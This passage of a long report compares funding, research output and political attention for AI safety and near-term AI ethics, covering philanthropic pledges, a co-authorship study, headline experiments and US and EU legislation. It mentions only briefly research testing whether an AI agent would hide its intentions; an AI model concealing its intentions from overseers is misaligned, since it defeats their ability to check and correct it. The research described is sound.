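| Coefficient Giving | $168 million | 2024 | Committed | Technical AI safety, security, fieldbuilding | Coefficient Giving |
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | 2025 | Committed | Same | Coefficient Giving |
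| Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion | 2026 | Expected commitments | Same | Coefficient Giving |
| Humanity AI | $500 million | Five years from late 2025 | Pledged | Democracy, education, culture, labour, security | MacArthur Foundation |
| Humanity AI's shared fund | $18 million | 2026 | $8 million awarded, $10 million on offer | Mostly policy, community and public-interest groups | Ford Foundation |
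| OpenAI Foundation | About $41 million | 2025 | Granted | Nearly all community nonprofits | Slashdot, quoting the New York Times |
| OpenAI Foundation | $1 billion | Eight months to December 2026 | Approved, partly paid | All programmes, including disease research | 凤凰网 |

### Money that has not arrived yet

Charitable money from Anthropic's stock market listing in autumn 2026 could far exceed all of these amounts. The company listed at a value of $1.5 trillion, and KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that its seven founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the same valuation, into a public benefit fund.

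None of this money is guaranteed. Canelakes (2026) points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the founders can withdraw their pledge and that its value rises and falls with the share price. Employees may give a lot too, because Anthropic will add up to three dollars for each dollar they donate, but many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, calculated in May 2026 that wealth from the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. In September, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, put the figure at about $40 billion a year, or four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, stresses that Berger's number came from a model and assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would go public.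 The two estimates probably rest on much the same company valuations, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

Both estimates also cover giving to every cause. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose writings influenced many technology donors, sees the windfall as a rare chance to reduce extreme poverty, and animal welfare groups also hope for a share. Yet even small shares would matter a great deal to work on AI. If donors gave $40 billion a year, 5% for long-term AI risk would be $2 billion, twice what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. Another 1% for near-term ethics would be $400 million, four times Humanity AI's yearly average.

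The history of philanthropy is a reason to discount these sums. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". He thinks AI donors may be different because they have a sense of extreme peril and may hurry.

Even donors who hurry could struggle to find recipients. In *The Flood*, Leicht describes only a handful of AI safety advocacy organisations in Washington, most of which use similar tactics. New donors could overload these groups or hold their money back, and he thinks either would be a waste. He wants them to pay for a wider range of groups first. His complaint is about political advocacy and may not apply to laboratories, though Coefficient also writes that there are more promising projects than people to work on them.

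Stan points out another weakness in this source of money. If future gifts come largely from AI shares, a crash in the companies' value would also cut the budget of the people who check on them. For example, Coefficient pays for much of the work of Redwood, which helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

### Public money and academic posts

The totals so far cover only private giving. A full comparison would also include research councils, science agencies and government testing institutes, and could give quite different results. A country that funds research on algorithmic discrimination through ordinary grants for law, sociology or computer science may be spending a good deal on near-term ethics without a budget line for it. Spending on a government institute that tests advanced models is much easier to identify.

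Public money also comes with political conditions. In 2026 two members of Congress, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, published a draft of nearly 300 pages called the Great American AI Act. According to Leicht, the draft would strengthen and fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates advanced AI models. In return, federal law would override many state laws on AI development. Prominent safety groups rejected the bargain, and one, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan.

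Leicht liked the draft but grants that the groups' strategy was reasonable. They expect to get a better law by waiting, and some of their allies, such as labour unions and child safety groups, would never accept the override. This complicates measuring how public money is divided, because advocates for a field may turn down funding for it over something else in the bill.

Posts are harder to count than grants, because a dollar buys different amounts of staff in the two fields. If a researcher costs $250,000 a year with overheads, AI Now's $500,000 would pay for one person for two years. Redwood's $70 million would pay for 140 people over the same period if it all went on staff at that price. It won't all be spent that way, because Coefficient encourages its grantees to ask for more computing power and for salaries high enough to compete for the best people. A ten-to-one advantage in money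 therefore probably means a smaller advantage in people.

Grants like these rarely create permanent posts. At the same assumed cost, the university in the first example would need $7.5 million, before any pay rises, to employ one of its finalists for thirty years. A $500,000 grant would cover less than a tenth of that. Even Epoch's $68 million runs out after three years. A university that hires with such money must be ready to pay the salary itself later, and it may hesitate if it suspects the donors will be funding something else by then.

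Some of the new money is nevertheless meant to change what academics work on. Coefficient gave an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation.

Funders are also competing with AI companies for staff. Coefficient believes many people at the leading companies could do more good by starting their own projects, and it has set up a programme called Project Tailwind to find and fund them. If this works, some of the money will bring back people the companies hired away from research elsewhere. The programme could equally well push up salaries on both sides.

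A good measure of how posts are divided would count job advertisements, faculty hires and doctoral fellowships by field and year. The number of people who publish is a poor substitute because it includes students and company staff and doesn't show who has a permanent job, but it does cover both fields using the same method.

### What the conference papers show

The two fields have almost equal numbers of papers. Roytburg and Miller, whose map of co-authors appeared earlier, started with 102,329 papers from their twelve conferences and narrowed them to 6,442 on safety or ethics. They classified 2,874 as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely about ethics and 609 as mixed. The papers are split more evenly than the grants, but they go back to 2020, and most of Coefficient's money is too recent to have led to any papers.

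Roytburg and Miller listed 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking" and "red teaming" (attacking a system to find its faults), and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias" and "facial recognition". For each paper that matched at least one term, they used a language model to classify whether it was mainly about safety or ethics, based on its title and abstract. The terms matched 11,831 papers, and the language model excluded nearly half of them.

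Each remaining paper's score is the number of safety terms it matched divided by the total number of safety and ethics terms it matched. A score of 1 means pure safety, 0 means pure ethics, and anything in between is mixed. For example, a paper that matched three ethics terms and one safety term would score 0.25. An author's score combines the scores of their papers in the same way.

Roytburg and Miller tested the terms on 225 hand-labelled papers. The safety terms caught 91% of the safety papers, but the ethics terms caught only 80% of the ethics papers. The terms also picked up many unrelated papers, which made the second step necessary. That step worked well, and two human judges agreed closely with the language model's decisions, but it could not recover papers that the terms had missed. The test papers came from the same surveys that had supplied the terms, so the terms probably miss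 more in ordinary use. Because the terms missed a larger share of ethics papers, the near-tie may hide a modest lead for ethics.

The choice of conferences matters at least as much. The two specialised ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES, supplied 1,349 of the papers, about a fifth of the total. The one specialised safety conference, SaTML, supplied 112. Roytburg and Miller left out journals, company reports and papers that had not been peer reviewed. Philosophers and lawyers who write about AI often publish in journals, and safety researchers often post their work online without submitting it to a conference, so the study misses work from both fields. It can't show which field it undercounts more.

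Of the 20,690 authors, 9,634 counted as pure safety, 7,264 as pure ethics and 3,792 (18%) as mixed. Among the 4,564 who wrote at least two of the papers, 1,233 were pure safety, 1,003 pure ethics and 2,328 (51%) mixed. Part of the increase in the mixed share is automatic, because each additional paper is another chance to match a term from the other list.

This affects how to read the study's main result, that 83.1% of co-authorship links stay within one community. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links stay within their own group. These two percentages combine to exactly 83.1% if one leaves out every link to a mixed author. The overall figure can be higher than both because a link between the groups lowers each group's percentage but counts only once in the total. The 83.1% therefore seems to describe only the purer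 half of the regular authors. The separation among them is real, since random mixing would keep only about half of their links within a group.

The abstract also says that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but the results table gives this figure for authors, not papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. As with the top 1%, randomly shuffling the labels barely changes the figure, lowering it to 86.4%. The result therefore doesn't show that a funder could join the two fields, or permanently split them, by targeting that 5%.

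Another of their measures makes the divide look smaller still. A randomly chosen safety researcher and ethics researcher have a 16.9% chance of being connected by a chain of at most five co-authorships. The chance is 23.6% for two safety researchers and 15.0% for two ethics researchers. Ethics researchers are therefore slightly less likely to be connected to each other than to safety researchers, which suggests that near-term ethics is itself several communities that seldom write together.

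### Why researchers are hard to move

Suppose a science ministry decides it has too many specialists in fairness and too few in loss of control. It can change its call for applications in a month, but the specialists would need longer to change fields. Someone who audits hiring software knows discrimination law, the habits of personnel departments and the statistics of unequal error rates. To test whether an AI agent would hide its intentions, she would need different methods, probably much more computing power, and colleagues who already do such work. If nearly all her co-authors are in her own field, she knows few people who could teach her or recommend her.

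The same applies to researchers moving from safety to ethics. Roytburg and Miller describe the two fields' standards of evidence as almost entirely separate, with safety researchers attacking models to provoke failures and ethics researchers auditing them for bias in their social setting. A safety engineer who moved to court software could find a model's faults quickly, but might not know which ones a judge would care about or how to interview defendants.

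Sudden increases in funding go first to people already in the field, as larger budgets and higher salaries, and newcomers arrive over several years. Roytburg and Miller would like to make it easier to move between the fields through shared tests, joint conference sessions and doctoral workshops, and review panels drawn from both sides. It is somewhat encouraging that half of the regular authors in their data have already worked on both kinds of topic, at least by the crude test of vocabulary.

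### What should count as safety work?

Roytburg and Miller's 2,874 safety papers include work on present AI systems as well as long-term risk. Only one of the eight groups of safety terms is about catastrophes. The others include "AI robustness", "testing", "guardrails" and "human feedback", which researchers often use when writing about today's models. The instructions to the language model give a paper on making large language models less likely to produce harmful content as an example of a safety paper. A strict count of research on catastrophic risk would be lower, perhaps much lower. The ethics count is also broad and includes papers on copyright, deepfakes and the use of AI in education.

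Adding the companies' own teams would change the totals again. The philanthropic figures exclude the people who work on safety at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many of them do the same sort of research as Redwood, so leaving them out understates the amount of long-term risk research. But a company may well also use "safety" to describe stopping its chatbot from insulting customers. Employees who keep a hiring product within discrimination law should be counted as working on present harms. A fair count would classify people by the work they do rather than by the name of their team.

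In September 2026 OpenAI promised $1 billion to help protect water utilities, power grids, community banks and other essential services from AI-driven attacks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* reports that the pledge consists of subsidised access to OpenAI's own security tools, along with training and technical support. The help may be valuable, but OpenAI sets the price of its tools, so it largely decides how much help $1 billion buys. Adding the pledge to Coefficient's commitments would double the apparent size of the field without any new research grants.

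Olson had the same difficulty classifying Anthropic in 2023, when it had raised $1.2 billion, some of it from people who usually gave to AI safety. She called such companies a grey area because they say they are preventing catastrophe while racing to build more powerful AI. If all of Anthropic's spending counted as safety work, long-term risk would be one of the best-funded research topics in the world. Hardly anyone in near-term ethics would accept that classification, and many safety researchers would also reject it.

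### Both fields beside the spending on AI itself

OpenAI expects its cash burn, the amount it spends beyond what it takes in, to be $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). The figures come from unnamed people familiar with the company's finances, via The Information and Reuters. The same report projects that OpenAI's revenue will triple to $105 billion in 2027, so revenue in 2026 must be about $35 billion, and total spending that year could be near $80 billion. Some of that spending goes to answering customers' questions rather than to development.

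Coefficient's billion is about 1/45 of OpenAI's cash burn, and Humanity AI's yearly average is about 1/450. Including other AI companies would make the contrast greater. The comparison doesn't prove that either field needs more money, because building a large model takes enormous amounts of hardware and studying its effects often doesn't. But it does show that the two fields are arguing over sums that are small next to AI company spending. If the ten foundations gave Coefficient their entire $100 million for a year, they would raise its AI safety budget by less than 10%, and near-term ethics would lose its largest identified source of money in this comparison.

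The disproportion is milder among the conference papers. Safety, ethics and mixed papers together made up 6.3% of the 102,329 that Roytburg and Miller started with. Almost all the rest were about other topics, such as making AI systems more capable or applying them to other problems. If OpenAI set aside 1% of its cash burn for outside research on the harms and dangers of AI, it would set aside $450 million, more than Coefficient committed to AI safety in all of 2025.

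## Does attention to extinction risk take attention from present harms?

Grants for long-term risk have grown much faster than grants for near-term ethics, but that doesn't show that one took money from the other. Near-term ethics might have been just as short of money if nobody had worried about extinction. People who call concern about extinction a distraction believe near-term ethics would then have had more funding, or at least more attention. Many of the best-known statements of this view date from 2023, in the months after the open letter calling for a pause and the one-sentence statement on extinction.

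### What the critics said

In June 2023 *Nature* ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public debates risk, quotes the editorial's closing claim that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The editors thought doomsday talk encouraged countries to race each other in AI and let a small group of technology executives dominate discussion of regulation.

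Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, complained the same month that "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" was hijacking attention from the problem regulators needed to solve. Gebru saw the warnings as a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI companies. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, wrote that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". In a passage quoted in the blog post *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, she points to software that wrongly identifies people as criminal suspects and self-driving cars that fail to track pedestrians, either of which can get someone killed without being superintelligent.

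Writing in Scientific American, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender added wage theft by management software and discrimination in housing and health care to the list of present harms. Britain's House of Lords took a milder position, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The Lords thought fears of extinction were exaggerated and should not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, but they did not rule out catastrophe.

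The complaint that extinction risk takes attention from present harms came back in September 2026, after Coxon's resignation from Anthropic put extinction on the front pages. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* argued that speculation about out-of-control AI helps people avoid thinking about AI that does exactly what its owners want. Its main example is Lavender, a system the Israeli army used to draw up kill lists in Gaza, according to the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* reported Bender's complaint about who counts as an expert, which was that the press gave people from the industry credulous interviews and either ignored the industry's critics or gave them a slot as sceptics.

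Few of these critics explained how the distraction works. An exception was a 2023 essay in the magazine *Noema* by Blake Richards and three co-authors, which argued that institutions have finite attention and that people take cues from one another about where to direct it. If other newspapers and committees are focusing on extinction, the next one will probably do the same. That is plausible, but the same mechanism could help near-term ethics if coverage of extinction prompts people to pay attention to AI in general.

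The critics were also concerned about different resources: Whittaker about regulators' attention, Bender about press coverage, and Buolamwini about money and legislation. Evidence that ordinary readers can worry about present harms and extinction risk at once would not show whether foundations that fund work on one spend less on the other.

### From four effects to a distraction

The most careful reconstruction of the claim is in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, by the philosopher Torben Swoboda and six co-authors. One co-author, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which has a stake in the answer because it organised the 2023 letter. Another, Carina Prunkl, co-wrote the critique of the labels "near-term" and "long-term".

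Their version has two premises. According to the first, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives come to dominate public discussion of AI policy, where they argue for regulating themselves.
- AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- Political leaders concentrate their legislative proposals on AI that doesn't exist yet.

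The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from harms that AI causes today. The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to deny one of them. Swoboda and colleagues dispute both. For each effect, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract from present harms.

Investment in generative AI did rise to $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the 2022 figure. But they think ChatGPT's success is a better explanation, since it could have produced both the investment and the fear. They also point out that more investment could pay for work on present harms.

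On the role of executives, they reply that academics, politicians and civil society groups also signed the extinction statement, and that executives in other industries dominated policy debates long before people worried about AI. Tobacco and energy companies, for example, usually played risks down. They concede that executives who push for self-regulation may well distract from present harms, but attribute this to ordinary commercial interest.

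They find little evidence that companies steer discussion away from present harms and towards future risks. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, its chief executive called the results unacceptable and took the feature offline. A company that frightened legislators about extinction would also risk being regulated sooner. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes, a present harm, and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

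They dispute the second premise, arguing that attention isn't always zero-sum and that concern about a very large risk can lead people to examine many smaller ones. They accept that there may be some distraction. For instance, removing bias from training data might be a priority for someone worried about present harms but useless to someone worried about extinction.

The prediction in these replies that frightening legislators would be risky for companies looks right, because members of Congress proposed several bills to control AI companies in the summer and autumn of 2026. The reply about executives now looks weaker. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all called for slower development, and journalists covered their calls extensively. The executives were not playing risks down as tobacco companies did, so the comparison with tobacco companies doesn't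 explain why they got so much coverage.

Even if both premises were true, the argument would show only that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, which doesn't settle how to divide money. To conclude that extinction should receive less attention, one must add the premise that the attention would do more good, or meet a stronger moral claim, if it went to present harms. A patient with a heart attack distracts a doctor from a patient with a sprained wrist, but the doctor should still treat the heart attack first. The distraction claim sounds like a criticism because its supporters already believe extinction is the less important problem. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% could accept the whole argument and still want more attention to move from present harms to extinction.

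### Three experiments with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people worry less about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which stops researchers from choosing a question to fit the results.

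One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be.

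The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. The effects on their view of immediate harms were small and went in both directions:

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | P-value after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| Same | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
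| Same | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Same | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Same | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Same | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Same | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

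A P-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference, and the adjustment accounts for the number of tests Hoes and Gilardi ran. Only the three effects with the lowest values are clear by the usual threshold of 0.05, and none of them is a fall in concern about immediate harms.

The drop of 0.42 points in the second experiment best fits the distraction claim, but it narrowly missed the threshold. It is also the largest change in the table, though the scales differ. The third experiment did not reproduce it. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the true effect there between about −0.2 and +0.4, which is consistent with a slight distraction but not with one as large as the second experiment suggested. One study out of two is not enough reason to believe the claim, though it does justify a fourth experiment, perhaps with more British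 participants.

Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. Oddly, they thought a catastrophe, if it happened, would have about the same impact as immediate harms. Either they had a fairly mild catastrophe in mind, or a ten-point scale is too narrow for people to show how much worse human extinction would be than job losses.

The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats the experiments as conclusive evidence that the distraction claim is false. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of" alertness to present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is also careful, reading the result as evidence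 about individuals, which leaves open the effects on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

That more cautious reading is right, mainly because respondents can raise their concern about one risk without lowering it for another. Someone can give both extinction and biased hiring software nine out of ten, but a foundation with $10 million cannot give $9 million to each. Hoes and Gilardi also measured petition signing and asked people to rank outcomes. These measures come closer to forcing a choice, but their article concentrates on the ratings.

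Another limitation is that the control group read no headlines, so the experiment tested the effect of adding five stories about extinction to a reader's day. The critics fear that editors will run those stories instead of ones about wrongful arrests. In that case, readers might know less about present harms without caring any less about the ones they had heard of. Reading five headlines in one afternoon may also affect people differently from the months of coverage in 2026.

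### What polls say about concern

Opinion polls have the same weakness. In a July 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the wording of the extinction statement, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). About 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with it in a 2024 survey. The Nation reports that by autumn 2026, Shor found that 64% of voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival.

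The two polls asked different questions, so the fall from 70% to 64% doesn't show that voters became less concerned. Someone can think extinction risk should be a global priority alongside pandemics and still consider extinction improbable. The pollsters didn't ask voters what they would give up in return. The distraction claim predicts that people became less worried about surveillance or discrimination in the meantime, but the two polls didn't measure this.

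*Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* (Schonander and MacCarthy, 2026) cites a spring 2025 Pew survey that found Americans more concerned about AI in general than people in any of 24 other countries. Almost half of Americans had little or no trust in their government to regulate AI effectively. People who hold both views may welcome almost any AI law, so a legislator who wants to act on present harms need not first persuade them to stop worrying about catastrophe.

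### The evidence from 2023

Swoboda and colleagues reply that existential risk can draw attention to other risks. They rely on an analysis from late 2023, whose author worked in AI governance and disclosed being closer to the long-term side. The author covered five kinds of evidence and called each inconclusive on its own.

One area the analysis examined was policy. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came after the spring's alarm about extinction and still dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Britain's AI Safety Summit, a few days later, gave the critics more support, since three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said they had left bias and misinformation to other international and national processes. That division of labour is sensible if the other processes get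 as much of ministers' time, which the analysis didn't measure.

The author also used Google search data from January 2022 onwards to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 near-term topics, organisations and people, allowing for interest in AI generally. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for Bender by 0.4, while searches about copyright fell by 0.3 and searches for "AI ethics" by 0.1. A rise of 0.3 standard deviations is equivalent to moving from the 50th percentile to the 62nd. The estimates for the other ten could not be distinguished from zero. The author conceded that the model was inaccurate and probably left out other causes.

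Prominent advocates for addressing present harms gained Twitter followers faster, if anything, during the alarm about extinction. Whittaker, Bender and Narayanan all saw sudden jumps. But people may have followed them for the dispute about extinction. If so, the critics became better known without the public learning more about present harms, such as those from hiring software.

The grants are the most relevant evidence for a dispute about money. The analysis listed what two large foundations had given three organisations that work on present harms:

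| Funder | Recipient | Year | Amount | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Algorithmic Justice League | 2019 | $0.21 million | Not given |
| Ford | Algorithmic Justice League | 2020 | $0.20 million | Not given |
| Ford | Algorithmic Justice League | 2021 | $0.57 million | 5 years |
| Ford | Algorithmic Justice League | August 2023 | $1.33 million | 3 years |
| Ford | AI for the People | 2021 | $0.30 million | Not given |
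| Ford | DAIR | 2021 | $1.00 million | 3 years |
| Ford | DAIR | August 2023 | $1.10 million | 2 years |
| MacArthur | Algorithmic Justice League | 2023 | $0.50 million | 2 years |
| MacArthur | AI for the People | 2021 | $0.20 million | 2 years |
| MacArthur | AI for the People | 2023 | $0.35 million | 2 years |
| MacArthur | DAIR | 2021 | $1.00 million | 2 years |

Ford's support for the Algorithmic Justice League rose from about $114,000 a year to about $443,000, but the total of all grants in the table rose only 7%, from $3.07 million in 2021 to $3.28 million in 2023. That is less than American inflation over those two years. So these organisations did not lose their funding when extinction became a popular topic, but the table doesn't show a large increase either. Foundations can also take months over a grant, so Ford may have settled on its August 2023 grants before that spring's alarm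 about extinction could have influenced the decision.

The author was somewhat suspicious of the comparison with climate science, which Vox had also drawn, even though it would have helped the author's side. Air pollution contributes to about 10% of deaths worldwide, so perhaps people *should* complain that climate change gets more attention. The author came to think that the debate about distraction mattered less than the debate about how large the risks are, because agreement about the risks would end the dispute over attention.

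### American laws on catastrophe and everyday harm

Legislation is a better test than Twitter followers because legislatures have limited time and leave a public record of how they use it. American states considered more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). The bills covered subjects as different as deepfakes, biased decision-making systems and rogue AI.

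Very few of the bills were about catastrophe, and by the autumn of 2025 only three prominent state bills had focused specifically on it: California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, its successor SB 53, which he signed in 2025, and New York's RAISE Act. Many of the other laws may have little to do with harm. But even if only one in five of the laws enacted in 2025 dealt with present harms, that would be nearly thirty laws.

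Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, deliberately limited it to catastrophic harms and told TechSpective (*Prudent Guardrails for the AI Race*, 2025) that "there are separate bills" on algorithmic bias. According to Lawfare, the version before the State Assembly applied to developers that spend at least $100 million on training. It required them to publish a safety protocol and guard against unreasonable risks of disasters that kill more than 100 people or do over $1 billion in damage. A biased hiring tool would never reach that threshold, but legislators could still regulate hiring tools in a separate law.

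Counting laws can mislead, though, because one strong law may matter more than thirty weak ones. Colorado had passed the first comprehensive state law on AI, with a duty of care and a ban on algorithmic discrimination. In March 2026, MacCleery reported in *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis* that legislators had just removed both, along with the required impact assessments. This was a serious loss for efforts to address present harms. But MacCleery blames more than 150 industry lobbyists, and nothing in her account suggests that concern about superintelligence distracted Colorado's senators.

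In Congress, the balance of attention shifted toward catastrophic risk during 2026. In April, Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) called the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors, the AI bill most likely to become law. By mid-September, after the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation, the discussion had moved to more drastic measures. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes a bill that would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over "imminent catastrophic risk". Another bill would require developers to be able to shut their systems down, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar planned to seek a permanent ban on superintelligence.

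The critics' claim that political leaders concentrate their proposals on future AI was weak when Newsom was signing deepfake bills, but it has since become stronger. However, WLRN chose its bills because they respond to fears of doomsday, so its list can't show what share of Congress's work they make up. The *AI Accountability Agenda* from Senator Markey's office contains a separate set of proposals on workers, children's privacy, bias, health care and data centres.

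The House had one week in September to act before recessing until after the midterm elections, so time spent on a kill switch left less time for chatbots for minors. But WLRN expected nothing substantive to pass on either subject. Speaker Mike Johnson said AI legislation could not be rushed. The administration's views were also an obstacle to both camps. President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", and in March the White House had urged Congress to override state AI laws and create no new regulator.

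Concern about catastrophe could do more damage to laws on present harms through a political bargain. Obernolte and Trahan's draft offered a gain in long-term safety but would have overridden state laws. If long-term advocates had accepted it, and if the override had reached laws on discrimination or privacy, the deal would have weakened protections against present harms. Prominent safety groups turned it down, so the best example of such a trade is one that long-term advocates refused. Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026 deserves the same scrutiny. Merchant (2026) reports in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* that it would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Merchant calls it a bad joke. Such a high threshold would do little harm to laws on present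 harms if they remained in force, but a lot if Congress passed the bill in their place.

Schonander and MacCarthy suggest two laws, one on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models and one on algorithmic decisions and consumer harms. Their plan is designed to please both camps, but it still leaves present harms involving energy use and jobs for later. They say the laws must be narrow to get the bipartisan support needed to pass.

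### Europe's delay

The European Union looks at first like the best case for the distraction claim. Its AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people for credit, and separate duties on general-purpose models, with extra ones for the most capable. The rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the high-risk duties were due to follow in August 2026. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* notes that lawmakers delayed and slimmed down key provisions. According to the National Law Review, an amending law that came into force in July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. People wrongly rejected by hiring software therefore have to wait for the Act's high-risk duties to apply, while its rules for the most capable models are already in effect.

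The original timetable explains part of this, because the Act adopted in 2024 scheduled the general-purpose rules a year before most of the high-risk ones. The European Commission argued for the delay because companies did not yet have the technical standards they needed to comply, and businesses had lobbied hard for relief. Neither reason concerns extinction. The general-purpose rules also cover copyright and documentation as well as catastrophic risk, and the amending law that introduced the delay added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

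Talk of extinction may still have helped to protect the general-purpose rules from a similar delay, but that would not mean it weakened the high-risk rules. Showing distraction would require evidence that negotiators gave up the high-risk deadlines to keep the rules on advanced models, or that the Commission moved staff from writing the standards to supervising those models.

### The complaint in reverse

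Advocates of work on long-term risk can make the same accusation. When California was considering SB 1047 in 2024, members of Congress wrote a letter opposing it, saying it neglected harms such as workplace displacement. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* reports that the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, called this "bad-faith whataboutism", and that no other bill of his had drawn lobbying from members of Congress. The Nation (2024) compared the argument to rejecting a bill on wildfires because it doesn't address floods. It added that California legislators had introduced more than 50 AI bills that year, many of them about the harms the critics raised.

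Newsom's veto of the bill is not enough to support The New Republic's claim that "Bad faith or not, it worked." His stated reasons included the burden on California's AI companies and the risk that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and industry had campaigned against the bill. The veto may have had little to do with present harms, just as the loss of Colorado's discrimination ban had little to do with extinction risk. Both camps have lost legislation to industry, which has more lobbyists than either, and each has been tempted to blame the other.

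Hoes and Gilardi's experiments could also directly test the reverse claim, that attention to present harms makes people less concerned about catastrophe, because one group read only about immediate harms and can be compared with the control group. The article charts both groups' ratings in the third experiment but reports no estimate of the difference between them, which anyone can calculate from the public data.

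### What crowding out would look like in a budget

Whether alarm about extinction risk takes money from work on present harms depends on how much that work would have received without the alarm. Suppose a foundation spends $20 million a year on AI, including $12 million on near-term ethics. After a year of alarming news, it raises the total to $30 million and gives near-term ethics $13 million. Near-term ethics now has a smaller share, 43% instead of 60%, but $1 million more, and neither change is enough to show whether the alarm helped or hurt it. If the foundation would otherwise have kept giving $12 million, the alarm added $1 million. If it had been planning to give $15 million, the alarm cost near-term ethics $2 million, even though its budget grew.

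Published totals can't show whether funding for extinction risk takes money from work on present harms. A foundation's internal plans could, especially a budget its board had approved before September 2026 and revised afterwards. Researchers could also compare institutions that fund all AI work from a single budget with those that keep money for present harms in a separate fund. If grants for present harms fell only at institutions with a single budget, crowding out would be the most likely explanation. The comparison would have to allow for the new money expected from Anthropic's stock market listing, which could increase funding for both fields and hide the effect.

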